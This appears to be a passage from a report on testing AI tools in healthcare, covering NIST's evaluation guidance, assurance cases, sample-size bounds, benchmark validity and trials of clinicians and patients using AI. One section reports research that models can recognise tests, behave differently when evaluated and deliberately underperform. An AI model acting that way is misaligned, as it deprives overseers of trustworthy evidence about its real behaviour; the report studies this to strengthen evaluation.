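In a similar example from NIST, an organisation that checks only the security of the model produces findings that omit the surrounding infrastructure and do not reflect the security of the system. Narrow concepts are easier to measure consistently, but they reveal less. An organisation could break "user satisfaction" down into automated metrics, or leave it broad and survey people, which costs more and gives less precise results. NIST also expects that TEVV may never fully address some heavily debated objectives, such as certain kinds of ethical behaviour. Because developers generally can't prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, many findings will be probabilities.

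NIST's *Measure*, part of the online playbook for its risk framework, suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance and document which risks they will not measure, and why. It is best to set the limits before the test, because a developer who already knows that a tool misses 1.4% of heart attacks can easily find reasons why 1.5% is acceptable.

### Designing an assessment

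The outline doesn't prescribe particular methods because NIST considers the field too unsettled. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a task group had not yet produced the zero draft itself in May 2026. In August NIST published a separate, more practical document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), and took comments until 6 October. The framework is a first draft, so the details may change.

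The draft offers a four-stage method with which an organisation designs its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. Events and Tools are the means of testing. They produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, a risk consultant's commentary, lists the four stages. A health authority might apply them to its triage tool like this:

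1. **Articulate and organize.** The authority writes down the decision it faces, which is whether nurses in its three emergency departments should use the tool for adults with chest pain. The patients' app and the ranked list of residents involve different decisions and need their own assessments.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses Blocks such as missed heart attacks, needless urgent scores and delays. One Event replays last year's records through the tool. Another runs the tool in the live departments for four weeks without showing nurses the scores. The Tools include a script that compares scores with final diagnoses and a log of response times.
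3. **Apply and measure.** Staff carry out both Events and record the results for each Block, broken down by patients' age and sex.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** The authority works out what the results mean for its decision. Suppose the replay found almost no missed heart attacks but the silent run found many. The reason might be that blood results reach the live system an hour after the nurse has to decide, so the replay gave the tool information that it would not have had at the time.

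The method's main merit is that it begins with a decision, which would make it hard to pass off an impressive but irrelevant score as an answer. Its drawback is that organisations choose their own measurements, so two suppliers' assessments may not be comparable, and a supplier could go through all four stages diligently with a question that was too easy. Marks regards this flexibility as part of the framework's value and worries more that compliance departments will turn the framework into a checklist. He notes that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The draft recommends combining several methods and testing under real conditions as well as on benchmarks.

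### An assurance case for the triage tool

Deciding whether to release a system takes an argument as well as test results. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. The developer states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims, gives evidence for each and records the doubts that would defeat it if confirmed. Here the top claim might be that version 4 of the tool is safe enough for nurses in the three departments to consult about adults with chest pain. The evidence below is invented.

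| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a missed heart attack covers the harm that matters | Doctors agreed on it and traced patients for 30 days after they left | The records omit people who died at home |
| The tool misses fewer than 1% of heart attacks among women and among men | It missed none in 400 consecutive heart-attack patients of each sex | The developer had trained the tool on some of those records |
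| The tool works with live data | A four-week silent run in all three departments | The run took place in June, and the departments are most crowded in winter |
| Nurses decide at least as well with the tool as without it | None yet | Nurses stop examining patients who get a low score |
| Nurses will use the version that the authority tested | The contract forbids unannounced updates | Another company supplies the underlying model and can change it |

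The top claim depends on all five sub-claims, and the fourth has no evidence. The authority could run a trial with nurses or weaken the top claim to say only that the tool is ready for such a trial. The doubt about the training data is especially damaging. If it is justified, the figure of 400 patients without a miss would still be correct, but it would no longer show how the tool performs on patients outside that data.

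The table also needs a sixth sub-claim about needless urgent scores, because a tool that marked every patient as urgent would never miss a heart attack but would be useless. Omissions like this are hard to spot because every row in the table may be sound. Developers are also badly placed to think of the most serious doubts about their own product, so people who did not build it should write the third column. NIST suggests separate testing teams and calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system.

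### How many clean trials are enough

The claim in the second row, a miss rate below 1%, is based on the tool missing nobody in 400 cases. If a tool fails on each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would be even less likely.

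Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

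A case counts as a trial only if the failure could have happened in it, so a test for missed heart attacks can count only patients who are having one. If two in every hundred patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, 300 trials require the records of 15,000 patients, and 30,000 trials require 1.5 million, which few health authorities have. A test before release therefore cannot show that very rare failures are as rare as people might want, and the developer has to make them less harmful, for example by having a nurse examine every patient whatever the score. Even the 1% bound allows for 20 missed heart attacks a year in a region that has 2,000.

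The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the real-world use the claim covers. Developers often write test cases themselves, and an invented heart-attack patient tends to have crushing pain that spreads down the left arm. Some real patients complain of indigestion or describe their symptoms through an interpreter. If 20% of real heart-attack patients present in ways the test set omits, the tool could miss all of them and still pass 300 trials without an error. Adding more textbook cases would lower the calculated bound on the failure rate without making it more relevant to real use.

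Test cases may also not be independent. Three hundred rewordings of 30 cases carry little more information than the 30 cases, for which the bound on the failure rate is about 10%. If the developer corrects each failure and reruns the same cases until none fails, the result shows only that the corrections worked on those cases. Difficult cases that testers choose on purpose can't provide a failure rate, but they are still worth having because they expose faults that a random sample might take years to reach.

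Each subgroup needs its own sample for the same reason. Suppose the tool misses none of the 3,000 heart-attack patients in the test, 60 of whom are women under 50. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1% for the whole sample but about 5% for the younger women. If the tool missed one in twenty of these women and nobody else, its overall miss rate would still be only 0.1%. To bring the bound for this group down to 1%, the developer needs 300 of these women. Ten groups would need 3,000 patients in total, or about 5,300 if the authority wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once.

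NIST suggests breaking results down by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. Getting enough cases for small groups may require pooling records from several hospitals or many years, though older records may reflect outdated medical practice. A developer who still can't find enough cases should report the wide range of uncertainty for that group instead of hiding it in the average. Breaking results down by group does not settle whether the tool is fair, because measures of fairness can conflict.

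### What a benchmark measures

Developers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply to any model. A hospital might see high scores on tests of "medical reasoning" and "bias" in a supplier's brochure. How much those scores mean depends on each test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality it is named after.

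Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 2,189 with the right keywords in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and coded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

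Reviewers found weaknesses in nearly every paper. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used at least some artificial ones. Many papers used questions that were readily available, which can distort results in ways that aren't obvious. For example, exams that ban calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

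Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers:

- define the phenomenon
- measure nothing else along with it
- choose representative tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test questions leaking into training data
- use statistics to compare models
- analyse errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

The review's exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences, and a benchmark that lacks a justification may still be good.

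A more direct check is whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order, as two benchmarks that both measure bias should. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed with each other, but about as well when their labels differed as when they matched. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by another model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

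BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a high score may mainly show that a model reads carefully.

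Safety benchmarks can agree weakly without being faulty, because bias may be several different things and two sound tests could each measure one of them. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not correct for general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Either way, a buyer told that a model "scored well on bias" can't tell what it did well. The authority would learn more about its triage tool from the miss rates for its own patient groups than from any general bias score.

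### The model and the system people meet

Even a valid test of a model may not apply to the product. When a nurse uses the product, software takes data from the hospital's record system, passes them to the model in a certain form, compares the answer with a threshold and shows her a colour on a screen. A fault in any of these steps can make a good model useless. If the record system exports a missing blood pressure reading as zero, the model may treat a healthy patient as dying.

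Engineers usually test complicated products one part at a time, then test the connections between the parts. NIST explains that this is hard with AI because models behave unpredictably, which makes it difficult to work out how they will affect the software around them. Parts that did well in one evaluation may also do worse where people interact with them differently. NIST describes current systems as brittle and says that organisations will need to rely on local evaluations. For the triage tool, this means testing the entire chain in each hospital, including with that hospital's late, abbreviated and incomplete records.

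A patient at home uses the same model in a different system. He types "funny feeling in my chest" where a nurse would enter a list of symptoms and measurements, and he may leave out the most important fact because he doesn't know it is important. A test on nurses' notes is therefore weak evidence of how well the system will work for him. The developer needs descriptions patients have written in their own words, with a later diagnosis for each.

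The ranked list needs a different measurement. The health authority can make only a limited number of home visits, so the test should measure whether residents above the cut-off need a visit more than those below it. A resident who seldom sees a doctor has a thin medical record, and the tool may give her a low score because it has so little data on her. A test set of emergency patients will not reveal this problem, since it contains only people who sought care. To find such cases, the authority would have to visit a random sample of low-ranked residents and find out how many needed help.

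### When the developer updates the model

Test results go out of date, so NIST expects some testing plans to need regular or continuous re-evaluation. The 400 clean trials in the assurance case were run on version 4, and on their own they are not evidence about version 5.

An update can change which patients a system misses without changing its overall error rate. Suppose versions 4 and 5 both miss ten heart attacks in a thousand, but version 4 misses mostly patients with diabetes and version 5 misses mostly younger women. Nurses who learned to double-check patients with diabetes do not yet know to double-check younger women. Nurses and the tool together can temporarily perform worse after an update, even if the tool itself has become more accurate.

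The developer can reuse the definition of a missed heart attack, and perhaps parts of the silent run if the data connections have not changed. The easiest check is to run both versions on the same cases and compare the outputs one by one. If both versions put each of 3,000 randomly chosen heart-attack patients on the same side of the urgency threshold, then by the same 3/*n* calculation they probably disagree on no more than about 0.1% of such patients, and the new miss rate can exceed the old one by no more than that. If they disagree more often, doctors can look at the disagreements first. The comparison loses its value if the developer used those cases to tune the new version, so the authority should hold some cases back.

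Changes outside the model can also make earlier test results unreliable. A hospital may adopt a new record system, a manager may lower the threshold, or the developer may rewrite the instructions it gives to a language model. The authority and the developer should therefore agree in advance which changes trigger a new test and who pays for it. Otherwise, they will be arguing over whether an update is "minor" when the developer is keen to release it. Monitoring after release can catch changes that nobody announced.

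### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. That assumption is reasonable for a conventional statistical model that turns a few measurements into a score, but it is no longer safe for advanced language models. The evidence comes from general-purpose models, though a developer might well build a triage tool on one.

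*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. These results don't show how often models consider the question unprompted, or how they act on the answer. But the paper cites experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered their internal signals of test awareness.

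*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on contributions from more than 100 experts. Its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), says that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A model may behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it infers that nobody will get hurt. It may also deliberately underperform, so that testers underestimate what it can do.

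Because of this, the developer can't infer from the test how the model will behave in real use, even with a larger sample. Thirty thousand clean trials show how the model behaves when it takes the situation for a test. They support a claim about patients only if the model would have behaved the same way with patients. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)*, a study of 37 open models, describes this as an unstated assumption behind safety benchmarks. It argues that benchmark claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

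A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested probably weakens the evidence for some sub-claims more than others. Recognising a heart attack from a set of symptoms is mostly a matter of skill, and a model can't show that skill in a test without having it. Good test results are weaker evidence of conduct, such as whether a model admits uncertainty or follows its instructions when no one is checking. Developers can reduce the problem by using real cases in their original form and by running the tool silently on live patients, where little distinguishes the test from ordinary work. They can also measure how easily a model recognises each of their tests, which is one purpose of EvalDetectBench. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it didn't notice.

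### Performance under stated conditions

A sound test before release supports a specific claim, such as "between January and June, in these three departments, version 4 missed no heart attack among 400 women and 400 men with chest pain". Each detail limits the claim, and shortening it to "clinically validated" removes the information a buyer needs. NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far the results generalise and the reasons for their choices. Marks suggests that buyers ask what the evaluation was meant to find out and what it left untested, which a hospital manager can do without training in statistics.

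The statement doesn't cover what nurses will do with the score. Patient outcomes depend on the nurse and the tool together, so only experiments that include both can measure them. The same applies to the patient at home, who might read "low urgency" as "nothing is wrong".

A test also can't establish whether the people affected accept the system. Even if the authority shows that its ranking of residents is accurate for every age group and neighbourhood, a resident could still object that nobody told her about it, or that a program shouldn't decide who gets a visit. To find out how many residents feel this way, the authority has to tell them about the ranking and ask.

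## Experiments with professionals who use AI at work

The assurance case for the triage tool had no evidence that nurses decide at least as well with the tool as without it. The tool's accuracy is not enough to show this. In experiments, a skilled person and an accurate program have often done no better together than one of them did alone, contrary to what a developer might expect. This is partly because people find it hard to combine a program's advice with what they already know.

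### Why good advice may not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked in turn with the image alone, with the image and an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the image and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions assessed have no definitive test.

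The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions did influence them, narrowing the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information of their own but combined it badly with the AI's.

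The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had already confidently ruled out a disease.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form:

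log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Someone who reasons correctly sets both *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only the new information the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave their own view about the right weight (*d* close to 1) but gave the AI's prediction too little (*b* below 1). They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image.

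Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3. The AI then flags the patient. If the flag were separate evidence, it might quadruple the odds to 4 to 3, and she would recommend treatment. But the AI is mostly reacting to the shadow she has already counted, so the flag should perhaps raise the odds only to 1 to 2. Giving the AI too little weight does no harm by itself, because she still moves toward the right odds, but counting the shadow twice can take her past them.

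A hypothetical reader who combined both sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance. The software was an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is out of date, but radiologists could double-count information just as easily with a newer system that reads the same image they do.

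Similar problems appear well beyond radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. If a hospital has already ruled out acting on the AI's output by itself, the comparison with people alone is the relevant one. The comparison with the better of the two matters to anyone who claims that putting a human in charge makes an accurate system safer.

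The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If that is right, human oversight will add less as AI systems become better at a task than the professionals who supervise them.

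One way around the difficulty is to combine human and AI judgements without relying on a person to weigh them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 written cases. Pooling human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors that partly cancelled out. This method would suit a panel that meets the next morning better than a nurse who must decide while treating a patient.

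### When the AI is wrong

A professional's main contribution to safety is catching the system's errors. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested how well 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses could catch them. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's predicted probability of an emergency, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

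Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in a score based on concern, so they don't directly measure harm to patients. Nearly all the participants were students, though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

In theory, the nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths, because the algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy when working alone. But participants got those cases wrong too when they saw a misleading prediction. Morey and colleagues doubt that laziness or deliberate deference was the cause. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

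The three researchers propose a method they call Joint Activity Testing, which they have used since 2020. It measures people and the system together on cases where the system does well, cases where it does moderately and cases where it fails, and it reports the results separately. An invented test of the triage tool shows why they object to a single average:

| Heart-attack patients in the test | Nurses alone recognise | Nurses with the tool recognise |
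|---|---|---|
| 100 whom the tool scores correctly | 95 | 99 |
| 5 whom the tool wrongly scores as non-urgent | 4 | 1 |
| All 105 | 99 | 100 |

The total improves by one patient, but the nurses have almost stopped catching the tool's mistakes. If an update or a change in the patient population made those mistakes more common, the small gain would become a loss.

Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored records, and specialists must design the cases. Morey and colleagues also accept that no test before release can cover every situation. They therefore want developers to patch the failures that tests uncover and also help professionals recognise and recover from unexpected ones.

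Doctors who have studied AI can be misled too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, had 44 participants, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% consulted. One group received error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

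The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the averages were 73.3% and 84.9%, and three of the six cases contained errors. Both groups had an AI to consult, so the trial measured the effect of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to working alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

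### Explanations and feedback

Explanations are a popular remedy. The European expert group asked for them, and the IEEE transparency standard awards a higher level to systems that can answer "why" questions. Proponents hope that professionals who see a system's reasons will accept its good advice and reject the bad, as people with calibrated trust should.

The experiments give this hope little support. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the nursing study, adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results, even though the highlighted data sometimes contradicted a wrong prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed"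 any effect the annotations had. The annotations might have had more influence if the prediction had been less prominent, so the study is evidence only against this way of presenting explanations.

Explanations may need to come with feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants had any chance to learn in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in a single session, without letting them practise first or showing them the correct answers afterwards. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right.

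Where participants received explanations without this feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. This makes sense, because people can learn which explanations accompany wrong answers only by finding out which answers were wrong. But the studies differed in many other ways, and none varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

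This is discouraging for the triage nurse, because she seldom learns what happened to the people she sent home. The health authority could trace patients for 30 days and regularly send each nurse a list of her cases, with the tool's score, her decision and the eventual diagnosis. The feedback would still arrive weeks late, and Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from delayed or noisy outcomes.

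A warning about a particular answer may be more useful than an explanation of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians had help judging the advice.

One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's advice along with its accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light. The rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. This group scored significantly higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The rating would fail where all the models make the same mistake.

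### Mammography in Sweden

Professionals working with AI did well in some large trials. The biggest, MASAI, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods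 correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. But chance could explain the difference, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that standard. There is stronger evidence that AI reduced the radiologists' workload, as they had 44% less reading to do.

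MASAI used AI partly to allocate work, though a radiologist still read every mammogram. The saving did not depend on radiologists correctly weighing the software's opinion against their own, which was the step that went wrong in the chest X-ray experiment. The trial compared two complete ways of screening, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images. It followed women for two years and counted their cancers, which is better evidence than agreement with a panel of experts.

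Another design builds professionals' knowledge into the software. CONCERN, a hospital early-warning system, uses signs that nurses are worried about a patient, who may look paler or seem slightly confused before the measurements change. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients whom the system monitored were roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care than those receiving usual care, which suggests that its warnings changed what staff did.

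### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has published unusually detailed evidence on how to fit a language model into clinical work. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes a clinician types during a visit and looks for mistakes. It shows a green tick if it finds none, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can reject it.

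*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Within each clinic, Penda randomly chose which clinicians got the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which visits involved AI, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

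Much of Penda's work before and during the study concerned matters that a test of the model alone would have missed:

- **Timing.** Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract, so the final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes.
- **Thresholds.** Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
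- **Speed.** Staff who watched clinicians at work discovered that the tool had become slow under heavy use. Engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds.
- **Habits.** Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already collected medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, while the advice could still change something.

Even so, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved at first. In a second phase, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers coached individuals and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians its alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. Penda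 was still improving the software during the first phase, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

There are reasons for caution about these results. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who judged the notes. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may mistake better records for better care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

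A separate randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation, measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on 9,691 people enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and its results make a large one unlikely.

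Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* points out that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may change few outcomes. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

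Without extra incentives to follow the alerts, clinicians in the trial followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Underreliance was evidently a bigger problem here than overreliance, the reverse of what the nursing study found.

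However, pressing clinicians to comply with red alerts is risky, because about 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda's earlier coaching ranked clinicians by how many of their visits ended with a red alert, so a clinician who rightly rejected a bad alert would rank lower. A health authority that copied this ranking would also need to check whether nurses still reject bad alerts.

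### What to validate for professional users

Medical researchers have guidelines for reporting such studies. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review, explains that DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early studies in live settings, emphasises human factors and signs of harm. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which cover trial protocols and trial reports, emphasise the software version, how people interact with the system, and differences between its training data and the data it now receives. These guidelines improve what researchers publish, but a study that follows them fully can still find that a tool makes clinicians perform worse.

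Before nurses rely on the triage tool, the health authority should know how well they perform with it and how often they catch its mistakes. Ordinary use yields little evidence on mistakes, since even a whole region might have only about 20 missed heart attacks a year. Simulations can include many more, as the trials with physicians did, without endangering anyone. But nurses who see an error in every second case may become more alert than nurses who see one a month, so a good result in a simulation may not hold in ordinary use.

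The authority should measure workload by timing tasks as well as by questionnaire. Morey and colleagues recount a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown applies to the tools of that time and is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is the more lasting lesson, and it has parallels in medicine. AI predictions slowed the radiologists by 4% and did not make them more accurate on average, yet 57 of the 104 who commented on the tool described it as helpful.

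Effects on skill take longer to appear. At Penda, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool. Agweyu and colleagues worry that long reliance on AI could instead erode skills, and cite a 2025 observational study of that risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The authority could measure the effect on skill by testing nurses without the tool before its introduction and again a year later, and comparing them with nurses who never used it. The results would also show how safely a department could run when the software fails.

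Finally, someone has to be accountable for mistakes. Penda's clinicians kept responsibility for every diagnosis, prescription and referral, which is the usual arrangement. This is fair only if the clinician had a realistic chance of noticing the error, but participants in the nursing study often could not tell when the AI was wrong. Other people also influence the decision, since the developer chose the model, the hospital set the threshold, and a manager may have discouraged overrides. Penda's incident reviews offer a better starting point than blaming whoever made the last decision. For incidents in the AI group, reviewers asked whether the tool's advice could have caused the harm, whether the tool failed to prevent it, or whether the tool could have prevented it if the clinician had seen the alert and acted on it. To answer these questions about an incident involving a triage nurse, the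 hospital needs a record of the software version, the score on her screen and the time she had to decide.

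## Experiments with lay users

Patients who use a triage app at home have to describe their own symptoms and judge the app's advice without a nurse's training. If they do either badly, the app can still fail them even if it does well on expert tests.

### Ten medical scenarios

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK online between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

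Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

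| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using a model (1.76 times the odds) | About as often as people using a model |

Having a model made people worse at naming a relevant condition and no better at deciding what to do. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

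The 94.9% is less impressive than it looks, because naming one suitable condition was enough to count as correct. The models alone were wrong more than four times in ten on the decision that matters most to a patient, so participants who followed their advice perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

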